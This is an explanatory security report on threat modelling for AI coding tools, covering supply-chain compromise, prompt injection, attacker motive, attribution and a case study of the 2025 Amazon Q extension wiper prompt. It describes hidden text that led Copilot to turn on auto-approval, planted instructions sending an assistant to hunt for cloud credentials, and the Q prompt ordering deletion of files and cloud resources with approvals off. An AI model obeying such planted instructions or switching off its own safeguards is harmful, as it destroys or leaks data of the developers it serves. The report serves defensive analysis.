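# Threat modelling for attacks on AI developer tools: motives, supply-chain compromise and attribution

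## What AI developer tools can reach and how they are compromised

AI developer tools use a language model to help people write, review, run or ship code. The simplest finish a line while the developer types it. The most powerful are coding agents, which take a request in ordinary language, edit files across a project, run commands, install other people's software and use the network, sometimes for long periods without anyone watching. Each tool also has supporting software: extensions that plug it into a code editor, connectors that link it to outside services, and packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that most programs use.

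Nearly all of this runs with the developer's own access, so anyone who tampers with one piece can steal, spy on or destroy much of what the developer can reach. In *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, Lazzaro (2025) describes how an intruder altered the official editor extension for Amazon's Q assistant, adding an instruction to wipe users' files. Security engineers plan for such attacks with a threat model, a structured account of what they want to protect, from whom, what routes an attacker could take, and what they do about it. Those routes depend largely on how the tools work.

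### The developer's machine

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, runs extensions with the same permissions as the editor itself, so an extension can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs, according to the editor's *Extension runtime security* documentation. An extension that tidies up spacing has the same access as one that runs a coding agent. Since version 1.97, the editor has prompted users to confirm that they trust an outside publisher the first time they install an extension from it. That confirmation also covers the publishers of any other extensions that the installed one depends on.

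A coding agent's reach varies more, because it depends on how the user runs it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete (L0) to an agent that starts maintenance work on its own (L5). Security changes most at L3 and L4. At L3 the agent begins to run commands instead of only proposing edits, so a mistake or a trick can affect the machine itself. At L4 the human stops approving individual steps and looks only at the finished result, typically a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared project). The same product can be at L2 when its user approves each change and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud.

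According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code starts with read-only permissions in manual mode and asks before it edits a file or runs a command that could modify the system. It writes only inside the folder where it started, and its file-reading tools need approval to read elsewhere. However, some built-in read-only commands run without approval and can read outside that folder unless the user restricts them. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the developer, and the agent reads outside its folder without asking. When a script launches the agent unattended, the agent skips its usual check that the user trusts a new codebase.

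Connectors extend an AI developer tool's reach beyond the laptop. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from late 2024 for linking agents to tools such as issue trackers, databases and chat channels. An agent uses a connector to receive outside text and send requests. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit their security.

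AI developer tools can also reach credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what an agent typically inherits from a developer's machine: an SSH key for logging in to servers, an access token for the code host GitHub, a cloud account profile, and a token for publishing packages. Most of these are bearer secrets, which anyone who holds them can use from any computer for anything they permit. Connectors often need credentials too. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access. How well a key is protected also depends on where it is stored. Claude Code stores its own keys in the Mac's protected keychain when it can, but on Windows and Linux it relies on file permissions, which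 offer little protection against a malicious program running under the same user account.

### From the repository to the laptop

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with software anywhere on its path from maintainer to user, so that victims receive hostile code from a source they trust. To release a bug fix for an extension, a maintainer, who has the right to change the project, adds the fix to the source repository. An automated build pipeline then tests the code, packages it and publishes it to an extension marketplace. Packages go instead to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The user's editor or agent then downloads the new version, often automatically.

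SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software on its way to users, pairs each step with a known attack. The earliest threat comes from someone who already has permission to change the code. A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, had access to the repository and pushed a change that redirected funds to themself. An outsider with a maintainer's stolen password has the same access. The attacker who targeted the programming language PHP broke into the server that held its repository and inserted two malicious changes. The SolarWinds attacker compromised the build platform with an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it. At Codecov, which makes a code-testing tool, an attacker with leaked credentials bypassed the repository and the pipeline and uploaded a malicious file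 to the storage from which users downloaded it.

An attacker can also use the store itself, by publishing a package under a name that resembles a popular one and waiting for somebody to mistype or misread it. This is called typosquatting. Stores do check what they host. Microsoft's marketplace, for example, scans every new extension and every update with several antivirus engines, runs it in an isolated machine, and signs it so that the editor can verify the file on arrival. The signature proves that the file came from the marketplace unaltered, but it is no evidence that the code was harmless when the marketplace received it.

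A package's dependencies are the other packages it needs to run. Each has its own maintainers, repository, pipeline and store entry, and so does every dependency of a dependency, which is why SLSA calls the threats recursive. An extension maker with excellent security can still ship an attacker's code from a dependency three layers down.

The files that configure and instruct coding agents give attackers an entry point that older tools had only in part. These files include project rules, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), connector declarations, and skills, which are bundles of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a task. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories for weak spots in such files. Of the 1,063 assembled setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% named at least one connector package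 without fixing its version. The same file can then fetch different code next month, so an attacker who takes over the package can reach the user without changing the repository. Of all 2,660 assembled setups, 15.4% had a connector package without a fixed version, very broad advance approvals for running commands, or both. The sample leans towards projects that advertise agent tooling, and the researchers counted risky declarations without testing whether anyone could exploit them.

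Attackers distribute malicious skills much as they do malicious packages. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes attackers who upload them under look-alike names or a trusted brand. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that publishing a skill takes little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub, the skill store for the OpenClaw agent, now scans every skill automatically, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). But one standard check on packages, comparing a file's hash (a kind of digital fingerprint), is not enough for skills. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this check shows whether anyone has altered the file, but not what its text will lead a model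 to do.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The natural way to do this to a coding agent is indirect, by putting the text in a README file, bug report, code comment or web page that the agent will open during ordinary work.

The weakness comes from how the agent assembles its input. Suppose a developer asks the agent to reorganise a codebase. The program around the model gathers the request, the project's instruction files, the relevant source code and the output of earlier commands, and joins them into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes. The model then predicts what should come next. If the prediction is a command, the program runs it, subject to any required approvals. Labels in the sequence can indicate which words came from the developer, but nothing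 forces the model's predictions to follow them.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that many engineers are misled by treating prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection. In SQL injection, a web form passes hostile text to a database, which executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending instructions and data separately, because databases treat the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training the model to give the user's instructions priority, but neither measure enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

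This sorting is even harder in software projects. Jha and colleagues note that documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as installation commands, so a filter cannot simply reject text that tells the reader to do something. Liu and colleagues' test attacks on 2025 versions of two popular assistants succeeded 41% to 84% of the time. They also describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that allowed text hidden in source files to make the assistant remove its own safeguard by changing the editor's settings to approve commands automatically.

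David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". It is therefore sensible to assume that some injections will work and to limit what the model can do.

### What is new and what is not

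Much of this predates AI coding agents. Extensions already had wide access, and developers already kept keys on their laptops. Lazzaro, discussing a malicious extension for the AI editor Cursor that emptied a developer's cryptocurrency wallet, observes that typosquatting works on any kind of software. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly reported that the attackers it saw in early 2026 had found no breakthrough way past the core security of leading models. They relied on traditional supply-chain tactics, putting malicious code in popular libraries and doctoring configuration files.

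The payload, the part of an attack that does what the attacker wants, has changed more. It can now be a paragraph of plain English, with no code for an antivirus engine to match. It can also be vague, because the victim's own tool can work out details of the machine that an attacker writing a conventional script would have to anticipate. When Liu and colleagues planted an instruction to find cloud credentials, the assistant first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the full search was inefficient.

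Fewer people read the commands, too. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) write in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that step-by-step approval is effective while developers keep it up, but that it takes constant attention and cancels most of the benefit of having an agent. They expect most developers to choose "allow all" eventually. This is probably the most important of the changes, because it weakens the defence against old attacks, such as poisoned packages, as well as new ones, such as prompt injection.

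The laptop also holds a newer target for theft, keys to commercial AI services. A thief can use one to run expensive models on somebody else's account, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a growing ecosystem of tools that pool accounts and relay requests to give attackers cheap, anonymous access. An intruder who gets into a company's AI systems could also use its internal models to find and collect sensitive documents. A survey of public GitHub that Ganesan cites found 81% more leaked AI-service secrets in 2025 than the year before. These keys are hard to protect because the agent needs one to reach its model, yet Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that the key must stay hidden from the component that is supposed to use it.

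### Capability, motive and attribution

Threat models for these tools mostly sort attackers by capability. Ganesan considers four: someone who controls text the agent reads, someone with code already running on the same machine, someone who operates servers the agent might contact, and someone who controls the software image of a cloud sandbox. Jha and colleagues define five classes by capability. They also list goals, but these are mostly technical outcomes such as intercepting data or inserting vulnerabilities.

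Motive is what the attacker wants from the attack, and it is separate from capability. Someone with a maintainer's stolen publishing token could collect keys to sell, watch a single company for a year, delete files, or embarrass the vendor. Each of these would cause different damage, even though the attacker would get in the same way.

Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated confidence, about who carried out an attack. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat it as a matter of degree. Forensic traces can often establish how an intruder got in, but investigators must form and test hypotheses about who did it and why, so uncertainty tends to grow as the questions broaden. They note one likely exception, which is that a financial motive is easier to identify than a political one.

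Attribution covers judgements at three levels. The most modest assigns an intrusion to an activity cluster, a set of incidents that share evidence such as servers, malware or victims. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, usually wants at least two related events and a written reason for grouping them, but does not need to know who is responsible. Microsoft similarly tracks a cluster as a "group in development" until it has high confidence in the actor's origin or identity.

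Before attributing activity to a named group or state, Unit 42 can assign it to a temporary threat group. Analysts use this label when they are confident that a single actor is responsible but cannot yet identify it. They normally observe the activity for at least six months before applying the label, and they require strong evidence from several reliable sources before naming an actor.

Attribution to a person identifies the human at the keyboard. It does not necessarily follow from the previous level of attribution, or lead to it. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes between the machine involved, the person who pressed the keys and the party ultimately responsible. Investigators might identify a hired operator and never learn who paid, or establish a government's role without naming anyone. According to Lin, which answer matters depends on what the decision-maker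 wants to do. A company can block a cluster's servers without knowing whose they are, but a prosecutor needs a defendant.

Unit 42 labels a cluster of activity as state-sponsored, criminal, mixed or unknown even when it has not identified the intruders. A published motive may therefore have been inferred from what they took and whom they targeted, before anyone knew who they were.

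## Theory: what an attacker's motive changes in a threat model

Not all threat models consider the attacker's motive. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, describes three approaches. A software-centric model starts from the software and lists what could go wrong with it, regardless of who might cause it. An attacker-centric model starts from the attackers and considers what each kind would want, and an asset-centric model starts from whatever is worth protecting. Shostack also notes that engineers use "threat" for both the person attacking a system and the thing that might go wrong. Two people can therefore agree on a list of threats to a coding agent while one is picturing thieves and the other is picturing leaked keys.

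### Listing what can go wrong

STRIDE is a software-centric checklist of six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *The Threats To Our Products* recommended that all the company's product teams use it while designing a product. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering with data or code, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Each threat violates a property the system should have. For example, tampering violates integrity, and information disclosure violates confidentiality. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm threats, but found that they did much better with some structure.

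To apply STRIDE to a coding agent, an engineer could draw a diagram of the agent, the developer's files, the package registry and the connectors, then check each part against the six threat categories. For a connector, the engineer would ask whether somebody could impersonate it, alter its replies or read the credentials the agent sends it. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, each category has its own set of possible mitigations, so an engineer who has classified a threat should know how to deal with it. The categories overlap a good deal, since someone who gains extra privileges can often use them to tamper with data.

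Motive is not part of STRIDE. If someone alters an editor extension, that is tampering, whether they want to steal keys or delete files, and code review is a sensible response to both. The engineer can still record the stolen keys as information disclosure and the deleted files as denial of service, but the six categories don't show which is more likely or would do more harm.

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides 15 trees for STRIDE threats and others for the common goals of running code on a server, a client or a mobile device. Nearly all are "OR" trees, in which success at any node achieves the goal. If the goal is to run code on a developer's laptop, the branches might include a poisoned package, a hijacked extension and a prompt injection, and blocking two of them would still leave the attacker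 a way in.

The goal in these trees is technical, such as running code. The attacker's motive, such as theft or destruction, would sit one level higher, and everything below that level would be the same for either motive.

### Rating the adversary

A team with a limited budget has to rank threats as well as list them. Under the 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors first estimate how likely an adversary is to start an attack, and then how likely the attack is to cause harm once started. They combine these estimates into an overall likelihood, then combine that with the size of the harm to determine the level of risk.

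The estimated likelihood that an adversary will start an attack depends on their capability, intent and targeting. NIST does not expect an attack from adversaries who know they lack the skill, do not think it would achieve their objectives, or are not targeting the organisation. Motive affects the estimate through intent. A gang that makes its money selling stolen keys gains little from a wiper, a payload designed to destroy data. An assessor would therefore rate a wiper attack by that gang as unlikely, even if the gang could easily carry one out.

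NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine the two likelihoods, provided it states its rule. An organisation could take the higher, the lower or a weighted average. It could also use only the likelihood of harm, assuming that adversaries will attempt anything that could do damage. This last rule leaves the attacker's intent and motive out of the calculation.

Under the other rules, a judgement about motive often lowers the risk rating. The risk from a single event is typically rated no higher than its impact, and a low likelihood can bring the rating down. An assessor who wrongly concludes that nobody would want to destroy a company's code will therefore underrate what may be the worst thing that could happen to it.

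### Intel's change of mind

The chipmaker Intel has tried modelling attackers both without and with their motives. Its staff used to mean different things by words such as "spy" and "hacker", which made their risk assessments slow and inconsistent. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes the library of 22 standard characters that the company created to fix this, including the Mobster, the Government Spy, the Disgruntled Employee and the Untrained Employee, who does harm by accident. Eight attributes define each character: whether they mean harm, whether they have inside access, what outcome they want, which legal limits they respect, what resources they have, what skills they have, what they intend to do to the asset, and how far they conceal themselves.

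Motive was not one of the eight attributes in Intel's library, though some of them are close to it. The possible outcomes include theft, damage and embarrassment. Visibility separates overt attackers, who reveal who they are, from covert ones, who hide their identity but not the attack, and clandestine ones, who hide both. Casey advises assessors to choose characters by their attributes instead of their names, because people bring preconceptions to a name. The characters are types of attacker, so a company can plan for Mobsters without attributing any attack to one. Intel did not intend the library for investigating real incidents.

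Intel deliberately left motive out of its library at first. According to Casey (2015), in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, the team believed that whether an attacker wanted fame or money "did not change our defense strategies". They changed their minds after using the library in risk assessments. Casey argues that motive narrows down an attacker's likely targets and shapes how intense and persistent the attack will be. Knowing the motive occasionally lets an employer address the cause, for example by offering counselling to a disgruntled employee before the situation becomes harmful.

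The team began with four motives and hoped to give each character one. It ended up with ten, plus labels for secondary and personal motives. For example, a Mobster mainly seeks organisational gain but may also want dominance over rivals. The team had not expected the difference between an organisation's motive and its members' motives to matter so much. The organisation's cause determines the targets, but a member's own reasons strongly influence what that person does. Someone who attacks computers for a government may be motivated by ideology, money or enjoyment.

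Casey suggests that this difference may explain why earlier attempts to predict attacks from an organisation's motive were inaccurate. The admission is awkward because the paper recommends using motive, and Casey does not test whether the new scheme predicts any better. The paper's evidence is Intel's experience and some plausible examples.

Almost the same ten motives appear in STIX, a format security teams use to share information about attackers. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025) lists them as accidental, coercion, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal gain, personal satisfaction, revenge and unpredictable. The standard separates motivation from goals. A thief's goal might be to steal credit card numbers, with personal gain as the motivation.

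Some attacks on developer tools fit this list badly. It has no entry for espionage, so an analyst would have to choose between organisational gain, ideology and dominance, depending on who seemed to be behind the attack. It also has no obvious place for someone who breaks into a tool to expose its maker's poor security. An older list, STIX's *MotivationVocab 1.1*, had an entry for "Security Awareness" under ideology. Analysts can add their own terms to the current list, but this makes labelling somewhat less consistent.

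### Goals in threat models for AI agents

The goals in other recent threat models for AI agents are mostly technical, like those that Jha and colleagues list. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* characterises an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The goal can be to extract private data, alter the agent's behaviour or disrupt its operation. A prankster who makes an agent print a slogan and a spy who makes it insert a hidden backdoor would both have the goal of altering its behaviour. Persistence, meaning whether the attack is a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions, is probably a better clue to motive because it reflects how patient the attacker is.

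In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) ran test attacks on an assistant that fixes bugs in GitHub projects. They defined two attackers by their access. A "contributor" could at most view the code and open issues, while an "owner" could also change the code. The attackers' objectives included getting the assistant to write a flawed patch, planting a weakness that would emerge only in other projects that used the code, and stealing confidential data. They did not explain why anyone would want these things, and did not need to, because they were testing what an attacker could do.

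*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to motive in its wording, because it calls its 19 attacker objectives the "why" behind attacks. But objectives such as hijacking an agent's goals or compromising its communications are usually steps towards something else. In STIX's terms, these objectives are goals, and the report leaves out the motivation behind them.

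### The case for leaving motive out

The best reason to ignore motive is that the same access can serve almost any purpose, as with the stolen publishing token. If a team can keep intruders out, it hardly matters what they wanted. Chang and colleagues classify prompt injection against groups of agents as goal hijacking, but acknowledge that it can also help an attacker steal data, manipulate a system or gain privileges. Unit 42 similarly describes attackers with one motive benefiting from tools and techniques associated with another, as when espionage helps prepare for cyber warfare.

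This is convincing for defences at the point of entry, but less so for what happens after someone gets in. Backups let a team restore deleted code, but they don't help if an attacker has stolen a copy. A credential that expires within the hour is of little use to a thief who hopes to sell it next week, but a wiper might finish deleting files before it expires. A team could ignore these differences if it expected to block every attack at entry, but it should not expect that with AI developer tools, given David C's warning that prompt injection may never go away.

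A threat model is about future attacks, so a team only needs to estimate how often each kind of attacker is likely to turn up. Sceptics can also point out that motives are hard to observe and that attackers may lie about them, but the team can make this estimate without knowing any particular attacker's motive. If an analyst calls a past intruder a thief because the malware copied keys, the label adds nothing to what the team already knew about that attack.

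Even a rough estimate may be biased. In 2007, Casey warned of a "TV news effect", in which the most publicised attackers seem to be the biggest threat and defenders spend too much of their budget on them. People who attack for notoriety publicise their attacks, while a successful spy may never be counted. Published incidents therefore probably overstate the share of attackers who seek notoriety, and a team that relies on these incidents should treat its estimates as ranges.

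Motives can also change. Someone who breaks in to steal keys may sell the access to a buyer who wants to destroy data. This is a good argument against giving each attacker a single fixed motive, and it makes ten categories look excessive for most software teams. A team should still consider motive, because if thieves sometimes sell access to saboteurs, it should raise its estimate of how likely destructive attacks are.

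### Where motive changes the plan

Motive affects which tools an attacker goes after. Casey expects Mobsters to take things they can easily turn into cash, and people who want notoriety to ignore assets that would bring them no attention. On this reasoning, the maker of a famous coding assistant should worry more about publicity seekers than the maintainer of an obscure connector should. A spy might choose the obscure connector if the target company uses it.

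Supply-chain compromise makes an attacker's motive less useful in the threat models of those who merely install the software. The attacker picks a package, and everyone who uses it becomes a possible victim. A small firm may have nothing that anyone especially wants and still download a wiper, so it should not assume that obscurity makes it safe. NIST's expectation that adversaries will not attack organisations they are not targeting does not fit this case well.

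How openly an attacker acts matters mainly for detection. A publicity seeker will probably announce the attack, so extra monitoring may add little beyond an earlier warning. Thieves usually hide their names, but some may not care whether the victim discovers the theft once they have the money. Discovery can end a spy's operation, so detailed logs that go back many months are more useful to a company that expects spies than to one that expects vandals.

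An attacker's patience affects defences that depend on time. Casey contrasts an ideologically motivated spy, who may work quietly for years, with a vandal, who acts conspicuously and soon loses interest. A release delay prevents a new version from being installed until it has been public for a set time. If a payload starts deleting files at once, other users may raise the alarm before the delay ends. A patient attacker could keep the payload dormant until after the delay, which would then help only if someone inspected the code in the meantime.

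Motive also affects which asset is harmed, and therefore which recovery measures are worth buying. For a familiar tool with a long record of attacks, a team may do just as well without considering motive, by listing possible outcomes, such as theft and destruction, and estimating how often each occurs. For a new tool with no record, the team has to reason from what attackers want. For example, it can expect a tool that collects cloud keys to attract thieves.

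### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to protect its developers from a compromised coding agent. It sorts attackers by whether they want to embarrass it, steal from it or destroy its data, and estimates its average yearly loss with a simple formula:

Yearly loss = sum over motives of (attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success)

All the figures that follow are invented.

| Motive | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
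|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Embarrassment | 0.2 | 0.1 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Theft | 1.0 | 0.1 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Destruction | 0.05 | 0.1 | $5 million | $25,000 |
| Total | | | | $66,000 |

The company is choosing between three measures. Isolating the agent more strictly would halve every attacker's chance of success. Short-lived credentials would cut the damage from theft by 60%, and better backups would cut the damage from destruction by 80%. The next table gives the yearly saving from each measure on its own, under three sets of assumptions about how often attackers try.

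| Measure | Original estimates | Destruction attempts doubled | One attempt per year for each motive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter isolation | $33,000 | $45,500 | $272,500 |
| Short-lived credentials | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Better backups | $20,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |

With the original estimates, isolation comes first and credentials second. Isolation stays first even if destructive attempts double from one every 20 years to one every ten, but backups overtake credentials once attempts exceed 0.06 per year, or about one every 17 years. No company could tell that rate from the original one by its own experience, so it should regard the order of credentials and backups as undecided.

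Isolation is less sensitive to motive because it halves every kind of loss. Backups would save more than isolation only if destruction accounted for over 62.5% of the expected loss, and credentials only if theft accounted for over 83%. In the original estimates, those shares are 38% and 61%. A team can therefore often choose preventive measures without thinking much about motive, but it needs to consider motive when choosing recovery measures.

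The last column shows one way of applying NIST's rule that adversaries will attempt anything harmful. The company stops estimating how common each motive is and assumes one attempt per year for each. Backups move to first place because the costliest kind of attack is now assumed to be as frequent as any other. The company is still assuming something about motive, that saboteurs are as common as thieves, even if it thinks it has left motive out.

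### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that isolation works equally well against all three groups. If saboteurs were patient enough to get around it, isolation would halve only the other two groups' chances. It would then save $20,500, which is less than credentials save and barely more than backups do. An attacker's motive can therefore affect the ranking of preventive measures too, if it changes how hard the attacker tries.

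It also assumes that each attack has one motive and does one kind of damage. If the thief, or someone who bought the access, deleted the company's data after one in 20 successful thefts, the expected loss would rise by $25,000, the same amount as if the number of destructive attempts doubled.

The example also assumes that attackers do not react to the defences. Thieves who keep finding expired credentials might move on to another company, which would make short-lived credentials more valuable than the table shows. They might also stay and steal source code instead, which would make short-lived credentials less valuable. NIST asks assessors to consider both deterrence and shifts of this kind when they estimate how likely an attack is.

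The table leaves out what the measures cost. If isolation cost $15,000 a year more than backups, backups would be the better buy even under the original estimates. The savings also cannot be added together, because short-lived credentials save nothing on a theft that isolation has already prevented. The three original savings total $77,000, which is more than the company expects to lose. Buying all three measures would save $55,000 and leave an expected loss of $11,000.

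An average is a poor guide to a loss that a company could not survive. The example estimates that an attacker would succeed in destroying data once in 200 years, for an average loss of $25,000 a year. But the full $5 million loss would come at once, so a company with $2 million in the bank could reasonably buy the backups first.

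## Case reports: attacks that embarrassed a vendor or carried destructive code

The best-documented destructive attack on an AI developer tool is the July 2025 compromise of Amazon's Q extension, which seems to have destroyed nothing. An intruder planted an instruction to wipe developers' files, and Amazon released it to users, but it failed to work. The intruder then claimed to have broken it on purpose. Whether that claim is true matters for a threat model, because the incident could be either a publicity stunt or a failed attempt to destroy developers' files.

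### How the prompt got into Amazon Q

The extension connects Amazon's assistant to Visual Studio Code. Its marketplace page showed more than 964,000 installs at the time, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). That figure counts all installs since the extension first appeared, so it is a poor guide to how many people received the tampered version.

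Amazon keeps the source code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can open a pull request. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, automatically ran proposed changes on its own build service, CodeBuild. The intruder used a pull request to extract the repository's access token from the build environment's memory (AWS, 2025). CodeBuild needs a token to fetch the source code, but this token also allowed changes to the code, so the intruder could add code directly.

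404 Media first reported the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The intruder told 404 Media that they opened a pull request in late June from an account with no special access and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". If AWS's account is right, no reviewer had to approve the malicious change, because the intruder already held a token that could write to the repository. Some early commentators concluded instead that Amazon had reviewed and merged a malicious pull request, and the security company Koi wondered how reviewers could have missed a build script that downloaded a replacement file.

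Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieced together what happened next from GitHub's records and an independent archive of public GitHub activity. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The account that later plants the prompt posts a complaint calling Amazon Q deceptive and useless |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The account adds the wiping prompt to a backup file |
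| 13 July, 20:30 | The account changes the packaging script so that it puts this file into the finished extension |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0, with the prompt inside |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon's developers reverse the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 without the prompt |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |

The packaging script swapped the files only when Amazon built a version for release, so ordinary tests would have shown nothing unusual.

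Zenity Labs found no trace in the archive of the June pull request under the account that later planted the prompt, but the intruder may have used a different one. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told The Stack that the code that extracted the token had still not been found. The Stack also reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other traces of the attacker's activity. The only sources for this part of the story are therefore AWS and the intruder.

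### How long users were exposed

Users could install the tampered version for about 31 and a half hours, measured between the two releases. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) and *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) both date version 1.85.0 to 24 July, which would extend the exposure window to about a week. That date must be wrong, because Amazon was already recommending 1.85 in the statement it gave 404 Media for its 23 July story.

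Koi wrote that the extension contained the wiping instructions for five days, counting from the change on 13 July to the repair on 18 July. For the first four of those days, the code was in the repository but Amazon had not yet released it. Amazon also removed version 1.84.0 from the marketplace by 23 July, though the exact date is less clear. Before the removal, somebody who deliberately chose an older version might still have been able to install it.

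### What AWS told its customers

In the prompt, the attacker told Q to return the machine to a "near-factory state". According to Red Hot Cyber's *A hacker compromises Amazon Q* (2025), the instructions were to start with the user's home folder, then use any AWS credentials Q could find to delete cloud servers, stored files and user accounts, and to keep a log of everything deleted. The code around the prompt launched Q with its approval requests switched off, so a working version would have carried out these deletions without the user's approval.

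AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, Pacific time, about 11 hours after the story broke and five days after its developers had removed the code. In it, AWS described an "attempted" modification and said that no end-users had been affected. AWS then changed the bulletin. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) quotes a revised version, in which AWS acknowledged that it had found a change to the code and said that improper formatting would have stopped it from working.

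On 23 July, an AWS spokesperson described updating to version 1.85 as "an added precaution". By 25 July, AWS was much more candid. Its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) said that the token had excessive permissions, that the release process had automatically included the malicious code, and that AWS had distributed it to users. It also told everyone to stop using version 1.84.0.

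The technology news site The Information pointed out that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers immediately. In the newsletter Last Week in AWS, Corey Quinn argued that AWS could not know that the attack had harmed nobody, because the log of deletions would have been on the users' own machines. AWS later published its syntax-error explanation, which answers much of Quinn's objection, because AWS did not need to inspect each machine if the code could not work on any of them.

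### Syntax error or deliberate defect

According to AWS, a syntax error prevented the malicious code from doing anything. The intruder told 404 Media that the code was "a wiper designed to be defective". Some users, however, reported that it had run on their machines without doing damage.

According to the official vulnerability entry, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) reproduces, the injected code ran whenever Visual Studio Code launched the extension, but the error stopped it from successfully calling Q. The users could therefore have seen the code run even if AWS is right that it did no harm.

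The intruder's explanation is also compatible with AWS's, because it gives a reason for the syntax error that AWS found had stopped the wiper. Someone who wanted to ship a wiper that looked dangerous but could not run might well break its syntax on purpose.

The main evidence for a deliberate defect is the skill of the rest of the attack. Bargury told The Stack that the intruder waited for a Sunday, copied the description of a harmless change and worked out how to get code through Amazon's build scripts without anyone noticing. It seems odd that someone so careful would fail at the last step, and The Stack called the error "likely intentional". But skilled programmers make syntax errors, and the intruder may have been in a hurry, since the account posted its complaint in the morning and planted the prompt the same evening.

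The prompt is ambiguous evidence of whether the attacker meant the wiper to run. It included instructions for Q to consult the manual for the cloud commands if necessary and to handle any errors. These instructions would be useful only if the wiper ran, but somebody staging a warning might have included them to make it convincing.

The timing of the intruder's claim weakens it. The claim appeared six days after the release, when the wiper had already failed, and anyone whose wiper had failed by accident would have good reason to say the same. A message describing the defect, dated before the release, would have been far stronger evidence. Given how much harm the intruder could have done with the same access, a deliberate defect still looks somewhat more likely than an accident, but the evidence doesn't justify high confidence.

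### What a declared motive proves

The intruder also said the attack was meant to "expose their 'AI' security theater" and to see whether Amazon would admit to its poor security. Analysts need to know that such a statement came from the attacker before they can use it. Red Hot Cyber reported that 404 Media had found an archived copy of 1.84.0 with the changes the intruder described. This confirms the changes, but they were also visible in a public repository, so describing them did not prove who had made them.

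Even a genuine statement shows only what the attacker wants people to believe. The attacker's conduct is usually better evidence, especially when the attacker gives something up. This intruder could have hidden a backdoor in a popular extension but instead used the access to "create a scene", as Bargury put it. A thief or spy would probably have stayed quiet. But this argument applies only to the activity that investigators found. AWS said the intruder also extracted the token for a second repository, which holds AWS's toolkit for the .NET programming platform. Bargury wondered whether other intrusions had gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

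The intruder's conduct also does not show whether the motive was a grudge or a wish to improve security. The complaint on the morning of 13 July, which Zenity Labs recovered, called for a boycott of Q because it did not work, and did not mention its security. PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'* reported that the intruder also left a link with an obscenity about Amazon in its address. An analyst using the STIX vocabulary could reasonably record revenge, notoriety or both. The declared motive may also be true, since someone can be angry with a company and still want to expose its weaknesses.

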